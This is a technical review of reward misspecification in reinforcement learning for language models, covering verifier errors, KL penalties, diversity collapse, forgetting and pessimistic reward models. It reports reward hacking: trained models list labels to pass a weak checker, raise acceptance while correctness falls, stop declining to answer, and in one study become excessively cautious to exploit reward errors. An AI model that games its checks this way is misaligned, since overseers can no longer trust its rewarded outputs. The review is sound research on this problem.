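A verifiable reward is only as reliable as the program that checks the answers. For example, code can pass all the available tests and still fail on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites an experiment in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The trained models often listed the label of each example instead of giving a rule, and the program accepted these answers because it only checked that the labels were right.

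Moya and colleagues analyse a check that accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the check accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, but if q also rises fast enough, the policy gives correct responses less often while its reward improves.

It may seem strange that q should rise at all, since correct responses and accepted errors earn the same reward. In their simplest example, a prompt has one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, and the policy stores a separate score for each. If the first two have probabilities p_G and p_H, the log-odds of the error against the correct response change at the rate

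(1 − p)·(p_H − p_G).

If the reward model accepts some errors as well as correct responses, whichever of the two is already more common gains on the other, because the policy produces it more often and so training reinforces it more often. In a neural network, an update that raises the probability of correct responses relative to rejected ones can also raise the probability of accepted errors even more.

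Moya and colleagues tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model that had to turn six digits into twelve by following a table. An automatic check scored each response 0 or 1 based only on the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended correctly but was otherwise wrong, and the researchers had first trained the model on a mixture that included copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, the check accepted 99.4% of responses, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. All five runs ended the same way. The researchers designed the check to fail, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such errors are in practice, but it shows that an automatic score of 0 or 1 doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

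A KL penalty provably limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence K never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate and β is the penalty coefficient. The probability of an accepted error can change by at most √(K/2).

With p₀ = 70% and β = 0.05, K can be as high as 6 nats. The limit on the change in error probability is then above 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. Guaranteeing a change below 10 points requires K to stay under 0.02 nats, and the limit on K is that low only if β is at least 15. With β = 15, even the exact penalised optimum would raise acceptance only from 70% to about 71%. These limits are cautious, but a penalty strong enough to guarantee safety this way would prevent nearly all learning.

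The check can't distinguish correct accepted responses from errors. Suppose half the accepted responses are correct, and the labels are swapped so that correct responses count as errors and errors count as correct. The check would return the same rewards, so training would produce the same policies. A method that reduced errors under one labelling would therefore reduce correct responses under the other. Moya and colleagues show that this applies to KL penalties and gradient regularisation unless developers have other knowledge about which accepted responses are correct. The improvements Ackermann and colleagues found are consistent with this, because the proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible error but still allows success on particular tasks.

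A KL penalty can still stop accepted errors from becoming more common relative to correct responses. With a reward of 0 or 1, the exact solution to the penalised objective multiplies the reference policy's probabilities for all accepted responses to a prompt by the same factor, so the ratio of correct responses to accepted errors doesn't change. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes the penalty as selecting one of the many solutions that are equally good under the binary reward alone.

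In the digit task, 30.5% of the initial responses were correct and 39.1% were accepted errors. If every prompt had that mixture, the exact solution with a very small β would be correct about 44% of the time, which is still less than half but far above the 2.2% in the actual runs. Moya and colleagues ran no experiment with a KL penalty, however, and a real optimiser might not reach this solution.

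Extra correctness labels worked much better. When the researchers checked every accepted response and used the results to push training away from errors, 97.2% of responses were correct. Checking a random quarter, about 72 responses per run, gave 95.2%.

### Accurate but incomplete rewards

A check can judge every final answer correctly and still fail to reward something that developers want. Hu and colleagues gave no reward for a wrong answer or for a response without an answer, so guessing could never lower the model's reward. Tu and colleagues call the side effects of such training a tax, and one is that models stop declining to answer. On one set of factual questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained to reason with reinforcement learning left only 63. Accuracy on the questions that both attempted stayed at about 17%. A version trained only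 to imitate a reasoning model's outputs left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning was not the only possible cause.

A KL penalty towards a model that often answers "I don't know" might preserve some of that behaviour, but it would also preserve the model's other behaviours, including bad ones. A reward that subtracts points for wrong answers would address the problem directly.

A reward for correct answers also leaves out the reasoning before the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that such a reward doesn't ensure that a model's written reasoning influences its answer, or that a reader could work out the answer from that reasoning. Adding a reward for both properties improved them without reducing accuracy.

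## Preserving a distribution of outputs

A reward can score every response correctly without specifying how often a policy should give each of several good ones. A KL penalty does specify this, because it depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the response. However accurate it becomes, a reward that scores one response at a time cannot do the same. A reward that scores several responses together could, but it is harder to define and to train on. The KL penalty is, however, a crude way to get variety, since it copies the starting model's proportions whether or not they are desirable.

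### Why a reward on single responses cannot ask for variety

Suppose a prompt has three equally good answers, A, B and C, and one bad answer, D. The reference policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 30%, 15%, 5% and 50%. The reward is correctly 1 for each good answer and 0 for D.

The expected reward, Σ π(y)·r(y), is an average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities. An average can't exceed its largest entry, so always giving the same top-scoring response is an optimal policy. A mixture does equally well only if all its responses share the top score, and then any other mixture of them does too. Here, always answering A earns 1, and so does an even split. Changing the scores can't make one particular mixture the only optimal policy. If we raise C's score above the others to make C more common, the optimal policy gives C every time.

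Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, and adding the KL penalty, which is not linear, leaves exactly one best policy. At β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of each good answer relative to D by e^10, or about 22,000, and leaves the proportions among the good answers unchanged. The policy gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and almost never gives D. A smaller β makes D even rarer but doesn't change the 60:30:10 split.

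That split depends on an exact tie between the rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out the odds between any two responses under the exact solution:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

With β = 0.001, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies one response's odds over another by more than 10^43. Learned reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so a penalty this weak preserves hardly any variety. The formula also gives the β at which two responses become equally likely. In one simulation, the reference policy was 6.7 times as likely to produce a response with a reward of 0.75 as one with a reward of 1. The formula gives β = 0.13 for this pair, and the trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

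### Training as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the main point of the KL penalty is to preserve a distribution. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the strength of the evidence. They treat the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, so the exact solution is the posterior, which training is meant to approximate. In the example, the prior odds of A against B are 2 to 1. Their rewards are equal, so the evidence favours neither and the odds stay at 2 to 1.

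They write that without the penalty, the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring responses, and that this problem is separate from both poor exploration and a misspecified reward. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one response were the best, they would not want a language model to produce only that response.

An experiment that Khalifa and colleagues published in 2021 illustrates the collapse. A language model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The trained model repeated the word as often as it could, even though one mention was enough. A reward that also measured fluency would have discouraged this repetition, but not writing the same fluent sentence about Paris every time.

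Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation one might want only the best output. They give two reasons to preserve the full distribution even so. It shows how uncertain the model is, and a model's single most likely output is often poor. The first reason holds however good the reward is, but the second fails if the reward is perfect, because a policy trained perfectly on it would give the best output, whichever output was most likely under the original model.

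Korbak and colleagues also point out that reward maximisation without the KL penalty degrades text, while a method that matches a target distribution without reinforcement learning gets results comparable to KL-penalised training. They conclude that matching the distribution explains the success of KL-penalised training. The Bayesian reading explains what the penalty does if the starting model is the right prior, but a model of internet text may not be the right prior for an assistant. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian reading offers little guidance on settings such as β.

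### Should variety be part of the reward?

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, disagreed with this argument in a 2022 online discussion. He thought that a policy should often end up with no randomness, because the best action is not random. Where variety matters, he wanted developers to work out what they care about and optimise that. He thought staying close to internet text was an odd way to get ten different samples, and regarded it as a shortcut that is useful until developers can write diversity into the reward.

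His example was a program that gets several attempts at a problem. Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, and each is equally likely to be. A program that gives the same answer twice succeeds half the time, and one that picks at random each time succeeds 75% of the time. A program that remembers its first attempt can switch to the other answer and always succeed, without any randomness. The second attempt should be rewarded for solving the problem given that the first failed.

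Christiano thought the KL penalty was useful because it keeps the policy exploring and slows the policy's changes so that the reward model can keep up. A better reward model would make it less important to slow those changes, but the penalty would still be useful for exploration.

Another participant replied that feedback may never be good enough for goals such as telling the truth, so staying close to existing data remains an important protection. This is the reward-error account again, which gives no reason for a penalty once the reward is right. Another reply held that human writing already reflects human values to some extent, so the reward model only has to supply a correction and be accurate on similar text. That argument also assumes that a good reward is hard to learn.

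A different objection to dropping regularisation would apply even with a perfect reward model. If developers want a program that predicts the world, then staying close to the data is part of the goal, and feedback should only pick out a part of the predicted distribution. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%, and a program earns a point when the weather it names is right. Always naming rain scores 70% on average, while naming rain 70% of the time, as a faithful simulator would, scores only 58%. Optimising this reward therefore destroys the distribution that made the program a good predictor.

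Developers who only need a forecast can avoid this by asking for a probability and penalising its squared error. The best single response is then "70%", which expresses the uncertainty directly. This doesn't help developers who want realistic samples, such as simulated weather records or survey answers, because they need the samples themselves to follow the right distribution.

### Rewards on sets of responses

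The linearity argument does not apply to a reward on a set of responses. Suppose the program independently draws three responses to the earlier prompt, and the reward is the number of different good answers among them. Always answering A earns 1, the 60:30:10 mixture earns 1.86 on average, and an even split earns 2.11 on average. The expected reward contains products of three probabilities, so it is not linear, and the even split is the single best policy. Christiano's proposal is therefore sound in principle. It also expresses the goal better than the KL penalty, which would have kept C at 10%.

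The main drawback is that someone has to define what counts as different. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards sets of outputs for both success and diversity, and works with any measure of diversity. The measure then becomes part of the reward and can be wrong. For example, a measure that counted differences in wording would reward three paraphrases of the same idea.

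Set rewards also make it harder to tell which responses contributed to the reward. In the same method, all the responses in a set share one advantage, so a wrong answer in an otherwise good and varied set becomes more likely. This is partly intended, because it encourages exploration. Set rewards also provide fewer scores, since three responses produce one score rather than three. Training can reuse responses across sets, since eight responses form 56 different sets of three, but then it has to score every set. *Poly-EPO* (2026) adapts the approach to language models and tries to reduce the sampling and computation it needs.

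The pass@k objective rewards a set of k responses if any of them is correct. This is not enough to preserve a range of outputs, because a model that knows one reliable answer already gets the full reward by repeating it. *Poly-EPO* also shows that pass@k always gives wrong answers a negative advantage, so it never encourages an unusual approach that has not yet worked.

A model can also put several answers in one response. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to list K different candidates and rewards it for each one that belongs to a known set of correct answers. If K is at least the size of that set, the best response lists them all. The linearity argument still applies, but giving the same complete list every time loses none of the correct answers. Training requires knowing all the correct answers and adding a separate reward to stop the model from repeating itself.

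Other methods adjust each response's reward according to how common that response is. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the reward by the outcome's frequency in the group of samples. In theory, the policy eventually produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one of them despite an entropy bonus. With the scaled reward, it covered all four, and its distance from the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In a four-dimensional version, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

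This method works best when a program can recognise two outcomes as the same. If eight free-form essays all count as different outcomes, each has a frequency of one eighth, and the scaling changes nothing. Producing outcomes in proportion to reward also means sometimes producing worse ones. If three answers had a reward of 1 and a fourth had a reward of 0.5, the policy would give the fourth 14% of the time.

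GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward to cancel the reference's preferences among good answers. Each response above a quality threshold gets the reward

r(z) + β·log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)),

where z is a good response that the reference often produces. In the example at β = 0.1, A keeps its reward of 1, B gets 1.07 and C gets 1.18, and the penalised optimum gives each of them a third of the time. Tests on language models and on models that generate molecules improved both quality and diversity. Here the penalty is part of the solution, but only after a correction for the proportions it would otherwise preserve.

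### When the starting model outweighs people's preferences

Keeping the starting model's proportions can also conflict with what people want. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that KL-penalised training can almost eliminate a minority preference even when the reward model represents everyone's preferences exactly.

Suppose 51% of people prefer tea to coffee, and a user asks for a drink suggestion. Maximising the reward alone produces tea every time. Xiao and colleagues want the model to suggest tea 51% of the time, which requires each response's probability to be proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. With a KL penalty at β = 1, this happens only if the starting model treats the two drinks equally. If it suggests coffee 99% of the time, the trained policy still suggests coffee about 99% of the time, although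 most people prefer tea. If the starting model never suggests tea, the trained policy won't either, whatever the reward, which Xiao and colleagues call extreme preference collapse.

Lowering β replaces this bias with another. Suppose the starting model suggests the drinks equally often. The policy then suggests tea 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01. Either way, a perfect reward model doesn't produce the distribution that Xiao and colleagues want.

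They prove that the right regulariser, apart from terms that don't affect the result, is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. Used alone on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, it produced unnatural text with a perplexity of 2,344 (roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 2,344 options at each token), compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. They therefore applied the entropy bonus only to responses to which the reference model assigned a reasonably high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 1.16 to 0.68 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The reference model was still useful for excluding gibberish, even though the relative probabilities it gave to sensible answers were a source of bias.

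In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the reference model often gave one of two sampled responses nearly all the probability. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this. If each token has a probability of 0.6, 20 extra tokens make a response about 27,000 times less likely. But these are probabilities of exact strings, and many strings can express the same opinion, so a large imbalance between two strings doesn't prove an equally large imbalance between opinions. Their measure also compares the policy with a learned reward model, so it doesn't measure how well the policy matches people's preferences.

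The proof also assumes that the goal is to match the population. Few people would want a program to give a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem 10% of the time because 10% of people believe it. Xiao and colleagues apply this goal only to questions of opinion or taste, where matching the population is a choice about what the program is for.

### Choosing among equally rewarded policies

Programmatic checks produce exact ties because every accepted response earns a reward of 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that as β goes to zero, the exact solution approaches the filtered model, which is the starting model with rejected responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Among all policies that always pass the check, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. In the earlier example, it is the 60:30:10 mixture.

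Theoretical results differ on whether a policy trained without a penalty converges to the best policy closest to the starting one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that it does, under suitable conditions, when policy-gradient training uses a 0-or-1 reward. But Sinha and colleagues derive that, for a policy that stores a separate score for each answer, the more common of two correct answers gains on the other, just as common errors gained on rarer correct answers in the analysis by Moya and colleagues.

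The two results differ because Shenfeld and colleagues model training as repeatedly removing the wrong answers and refitting the policy to what remains, which preserves the proportions of the right ones. Under Sinha and colleagues' analysis, A's share of the good answers in the example rises from 60% to about 88% as D falls from 50% to 1%. The drift slows as errors become rare, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero. Their analysis covers training on expected reward alone, although they say that collapse occurs whatever the regularisation. With a KL penalty, the 60:30:10 mixture is again the only optimum.

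That protection requires a model that can represent the filtered distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example where the model can't. Responses are three tokens long, each token is 0, 1 or 2, and a response passes the check if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, and the starting model produces a passing sequence 35% of the time. The trained policy's choice of last token can depend only on the middle token, not the first. It can still pass the check by repeating one token throughout.

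At β = 0.2, three sequences, 000, 111 and 222, had 97% of the probability. At β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%. The policy almost never produced the other six accepted sequences, which have about 49% of the probability in the filtered model. Lowering β to raise the pass rate had removed the variety that the penalty was meant to preserve.

Other policies with the same limited memory came much closer to the filtered model. But the one chosen to cover the filtered model's responses as well as possible passed the check only 39% of the time, so the collapse was partly due to a trade-off between accuracy and variety. Large language models keep the start of a response in context, so the problem is less severe for them. Still, for some simple checks, no standard language model can reproduce the filtered distribution exactly.

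Experiments suggest that a stronger KL penalty preserves diversity only partly. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty. With one, some diversity survives if the starting model is reasonably capable, but training accuracy is lower. *ARMOR* (2026) finds that as β rises, KL(π‖π_ref), the quantity in the penalty, falls sharply, while KL(π_ref‖π) falls much more slowly. KL(π_ref‖π) is large when the policy no longer produces responses that the reference model often gives, so the penalty can be small even when the policy has lost many of the reference model's solutions.

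Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) link the usual penalty to a common problem in training on verifiable rewards, where accuracy on one attempt rises but the chance of at least one success in many attempts falls. They propose other divergences. However, GX-Chen and colleagues show that a penalty on the reversed divergence also keeps the starting model's proportions among equally rewarded answers, so it doesn't make a rare good answer relatively more common. More spread also doesn't always help. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results in mathematics with the usual direction, probably because the reversed one kept the policy more random than the task required.

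### Forgetting earlier abilities

Training on one task can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. A perfect reward for mathematics problems does not penalise a model for becoming worse at following instructions. However, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning usually causes little forgetting, even without a KL penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, to GRPO without a KL penalty. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, GRPO preserved earlier abilities much better.

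The amount of forgetting closely followed KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task. To test this relation thoroughly, the researchers used a small network that classified images of digits as odd or even and had also learned to recognise clothing. The network could name any even digit for an even image, so many different policies were fully correct. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in how much the network forgot about clothing, and 71% of the variance in forgetting in the language-model experiments. Training the network to imitate the correct labels closest to its original outputs caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Staying close to the starting policy therefore seems to matter more for forgetting than the training method does.

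*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning. The next table gives its results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in percentage points. A negative loss means that other abilities improved slightly.

| Task used in training | Imitation: gain on the task | Imitation: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
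|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They then compared GRPO at β = 0.05 with GRPO at β = 0. Removing the penalty made little difference to gains or forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Forgetting stayed low because the training data came from the current policy. Imitation caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new examples at the start of each pass through the data, but a lot when all the examples came from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods that differed in where their data came from and whether they used wrong answers, and they also attributed the benefit to sampling from the current policy.

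The two groups disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that it did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. Neither group tested models above 8 billion parameters.

Forgetting also differs from the loss of variety in that a reward on single responses can detect forgetting. Developers can add prompts from earlier tasks to the training mixture and score the answers. The KL penalty takes fewer resources because it doesn't use these scores, but developers normally compute it only on the prompts they train on. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, the penalty protects other abilities only indirectly.

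## Moving the caution into the reward model

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty towards a reference policy. Several groups have tried to remove the penalty by making the reward model pessimistic, so that it gives low scores to responses it has little evidence about. This made the KL penalty unnecessary in at least one experiment with a small model, but most of these methods still use a reference policy in some part of their process.

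A pessimistic reward model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. Suppose it never overrates a response and underrates the best response by at most ε. The response it scores highest is then at most ε worse than the best one, because that response's true reward is at least its score, which is at least the best response's score, which is within ε of the best response's true reward. The model can underrate every other response by any amount. In the three-response example, the proxy gives the bad response C a score of 2 and the best response, B, a correct score of 1. Lowering C's score below 1 would be enough for an unpenalised policy to choose B every time.

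### Fine-tuning against best-of-n samples

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, propose a method called PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. It adds a step between the usual two:

1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons in the ordinary way.
2. For each prompt, draw 64 responses from the supervised model and take the one with the highest score. Adjust the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a response from the reference policy, while still fitting the comparisons. Repeat with the adjusted model.
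3. Train a policy on the resulting reward with no KL term.

The second step looks for the reward model r that solves

min over r, max over π, of V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + w·L(r),

where V_r(π) is the average score of policy π under r, L(r) is the loss on the comparisons, and w sets how much the comparisons count. Xu and colleagues set w to 10. Finding the policy that scores highest under a given reward model would normally take a full run of reinforcement learning. They avoid this by considering only policies that draw n responses and pick one. Among these, picking by r itself gives the highest average r, so sampling and scoring are enough.

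In the three-response example, a group of 64 samples contains C 47% of the time. Suppose that no comparison involves C. Lowering C's score then doesn't worsen the fit, so the fine-tuning lowers it until best-of-64 stops picking C. The fine-tuning then lowers B's score, but here the comparisons limit how far it falls. If all of them are between A and B and L is the average loss, B's lead over A shrinks from 1 to about 0.66 at w = 10. With w below about 3, B would lose its lead entirely, so too much pessimism can erase differences that the data support.

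### What PET achieved

The main experiment used billion-parameter policies and reward models to summarise Reddit posts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each summary with a human-written one. With best-of-64, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The improvement was 9.8 points with 16 samples and 2.6 points with 128, so its size is uncertain. With the ordinary reward model, the win rate was still rising at 128 samples, so PET's advantage there did not come from preventing a decline.

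Xu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO, which is a much harder test. The next table shows the win rates and the divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL (nats) | Win rate without penalty | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward model and improved the one trained on the pessimistic model. The improved policy ended 114 nats from the reference, so a large divergence does not by itself mean that a policy has exploited its reward. Both reward models fit the comparisons about equally well, so developers couldn't have told from that fit which one needed a penalty.

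The result is less impressive when compared with ordinary practice. PET's best policy won 40.8% of its comparisons with people's summaries, while a policy trained on the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty won 40.2%. In direct comparisons, PET's summaries beat those from KL-penalised training 57.2% of the time. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET's policy scored 98.3 out of 100 and the KL-penalised policy 91.8, though PET's average over two random seeds was 96.1. That score measures only sentiment, so it wouldn't detect the incoherent text that Ziegler and colleagues expected from unconstrained training on sentiment.

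Theory supports only part of this. Suppose that true rewards lie between −R and R, and that the class of possible reward models contains the true reward. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, best-of-n on the pessimistic reward falls short of any other best-of-n policy by at most

(1 + e^R)²·(C² + 1)·√(6·log(N/δ)) / (4√M),

where M is the number of comparisons, N measures the size of the class of reward models, and C measures how well the comparisons cover the other policy. C is infinite if some reward model in the class fits the data perfectly and still underestimates that policy's lead over the reference, and then there is no guarantee. The bound is also loose. With R = 3, C = 1 and log(N/δ) = 10, it takes about 82,000 comparisons to bring it below 6, which is the largest possible gap anyway.

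The theorem doesn't cover the PPO policy. Best-of-64 moves about 3.2 nats from the model it samples from, while PPO moved 114 nats from the reference. A response that the supervised model writes once in a million attempts would appear in about one in 16,000 groups of 64, so the fine-tuning almost never lowers its score directly. PET must have generalised from the responses it did penalise. That generalisation might not hold for a larger model or a longer run, since Xu and colleagues made only one pass through the training data. The experiment also kept PPO's clipping, which limits each update, when it removed the penalty for moving away from the reference.

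### Ensembles and information bottlenecks

An older way to detect uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In work presented in 2024, Coste and colleagues trained policies on the lowest score in such an ensemble, or on the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five models score B between 0.8 and 1.2, and score C at 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1. C has the higher average, 1.8, but its lowest score is −1, so a policy trained on the lowest score would choose B.

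This works only for errors that the models don't share. All five may overrate very long answers, for example, if they learned from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues later concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to stop the reward model from learning irrelevant features. Their model, InfoRM, encodes each response as a list of numbers with random noise added and computes the reward from that list. Training penalises the KL divergence between the distribution of these numbers and a standard normal distribution. Keeping a detail about a response increases this penalty, so the model drops details that don't help it predict preferences, though a feature such as length can survive if it predicts the labels. The method left accuracy on the training distribution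 almost unchanged, at about 74% on helpfulness comparisons for a Llama 2 model, but raised accuracy on a separate benchmark from 64.9% to 68.7%.

The InfoRM paper compared policies trained on InfoRM without a penalty to policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, using GPT-4 as the judge. The next table shows how often InfoRM's policy won and lost, and the rest were ties. In the last column, InfoRM's policy was also trained with a penalty.

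| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmlessness, InfoRM with its own penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 64% won, 10% lost | 35% won, 28% lost | 43% won, 16% lost |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 71% won, 9% lost | 38% won, 33% lost | 45% won, 20% lost |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 62% won, 15% lost | 30% won, 38% lost | 34% won, 27% lost |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 63% won, 12% lost | 25% won, 27% lost | 42% won, 19% lost |

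The better reward model clearly outperformed the KL penalty on requests for help, but it did worse on harmful requests for two of the four models. Miao and colleagues found that policies trained with it still exploited errors on harmful requests, for example by becoming excessively cautious.

The responses GPT-4 identified as hacked lay far from the supervised model's responses in InfoRM's encoding. An additional penalty is proportional to this distance, scaled by how much the supervised model's responses normally vary in each direction. This penalty is provably a form of pessimism. Like a KL penalty, it keeps the policy close to a starting model, but it measures closeness by the features that matter for the reward instead of by the probability of each token. The policy can still use phrasing the starting model rarely would, and adding this penalty to InfoRM worked much better on helpfulness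 than adding a KL penalty.

### Hedging against regret

Choosing the policy with the best worst-case reward can be too cautious. Wang and colleagues, who call the KL penalty a last-resort hedge, minimise the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the chosen policy's reward and the best policy's reward under the same possible reward function. They assume the scores for a prompt may be wrong by a total of δ points.

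With the three-response proxy and δ = 2, the policy with the best worst-case reward gives C and B a probability of 50% each, while the policy with the lowest worst-case regret gives C 75% and B 25%. If the proxy scores are right, the regret-minimising policy averages a reward of 1.75 and the more cautious policy averages 1.5. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-minimising policy has this advantage whenever the proxy ranks the responses correctly. But if C's true reward is −1, as in the original example, the regret-minimising policy averages −0.5 and the more cautious policy averages 0, both below the reference policy's 0.28. Their algorithm assumes the same margin of error for every response, so it can't account for the lack of comparisons involving C.

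In practice, the method adds a bonus to the reward for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives. The allowance for error grows in proportion to the KL divergence from the initial model. This divergence still determines how much the policy hedges, even though the method doesn't subtract it from the reward.

Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method, without a KL penalty. They used a stronger reward model to measure the highest true reward each run reached. The next table gives gains over the initial policy, averaged over five runs.

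| Method | Highest gain in true reward | Gain in proxy reward at that point | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Ensemble, penalising disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

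Ensembles and InfoRM did worse here than ordinary GRPO, which conflicts with the results of Miao and colleagues. The policies here were much smaller, and comparing highest scores ignores whether a method prevents a later decline, so the two studies may be measuring different things. Wang and colleagues also note that all the methods can deteriorate once the policy drifts too far, so even the best one might need early stopping. They tuned that method's settings with the stronger reward model. No run had a KL penalty, so the experiment can't show whether the method would replace one.

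### Retraining on the current policy's responses

Pessimism works with the comparisons developers already have. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the responses the policy now produces, as Ziegler and colleagues did. This works but is slow and expensive, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out.

A limit on the policy's movement then serves the temporary purpose Christiano described, letting the reward model keep up. In the same comment, on the blog post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, he added more speculatively that slow change might also protect the judgement of a human overseer with limited abilities. The relevant distance is from the policy whose responses people last compared, which is no longer the starting model after the first round.

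Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much retraining helps. They ran four rounds, each with preferences on 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences. They used a KL penalty, but at β = 0.0001 a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points.

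In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model stayed above zero even at high divergences. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. Using only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, although the reward model then had no more data than in the first round, so the improvement came partly from which outputs were compared and not just from the number of comparisons.

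Gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every variant. Gao and colleagues' fitted curve also implies diminishing returns. For a fixed total distance, a third round adds 58% as much true reward as the second, and a fourth adds 42% as much as the second. The curve matches the observed gains only roughly, because the calculation assumes that each round starts from the policy the previous round produced.

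When Wolf and colleagues carried the policy over from one round to the next in this way, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to a loss of entropy, which left the policy with too little variety to learn from. New comparisons can correct the reward model, but they don't undo what the policy has already learned from the old one. Restarting the policy does, but limits it to what it can learn in a single round.

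How often developers need to retrain remains unclear. Wolf and colleagues kept the length of each round fixed, and more rounds also meant more labels. A better test would compare a few long rounds with many short ones, using the same total number of labels.

### Removed or relocated

PET trains the policy without a KL penalty, but it moves the regularisation into the reward model. Its reward depends on the supervised model that supplies the samples, the reference policy that supplies the baseline, and a coefficient w that developers have to choose, much as they choose β. Fine-tuning the first reward model helps because that model might be wrong. If it were perfect, fine-tuning would only make it worse, as it did when it shrank B's correct lead over A.

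Moving the caution into the reward model still makes a difference. KL-penalised training also maximises a single score, r − β·log(π/π_ref), but the score for a given response changes whenever the policy does. PET produces a fixed function of the prompt and the response, so any algorithm can optimise it and developers can check which responses it penalises. The lowest score in an ensemble is also fixed in this way, as is InfoRM's reward minus its distance penalty. The bonus used by Wang and colleagues isn't, because it depends on how likely the current policy is to give each response.

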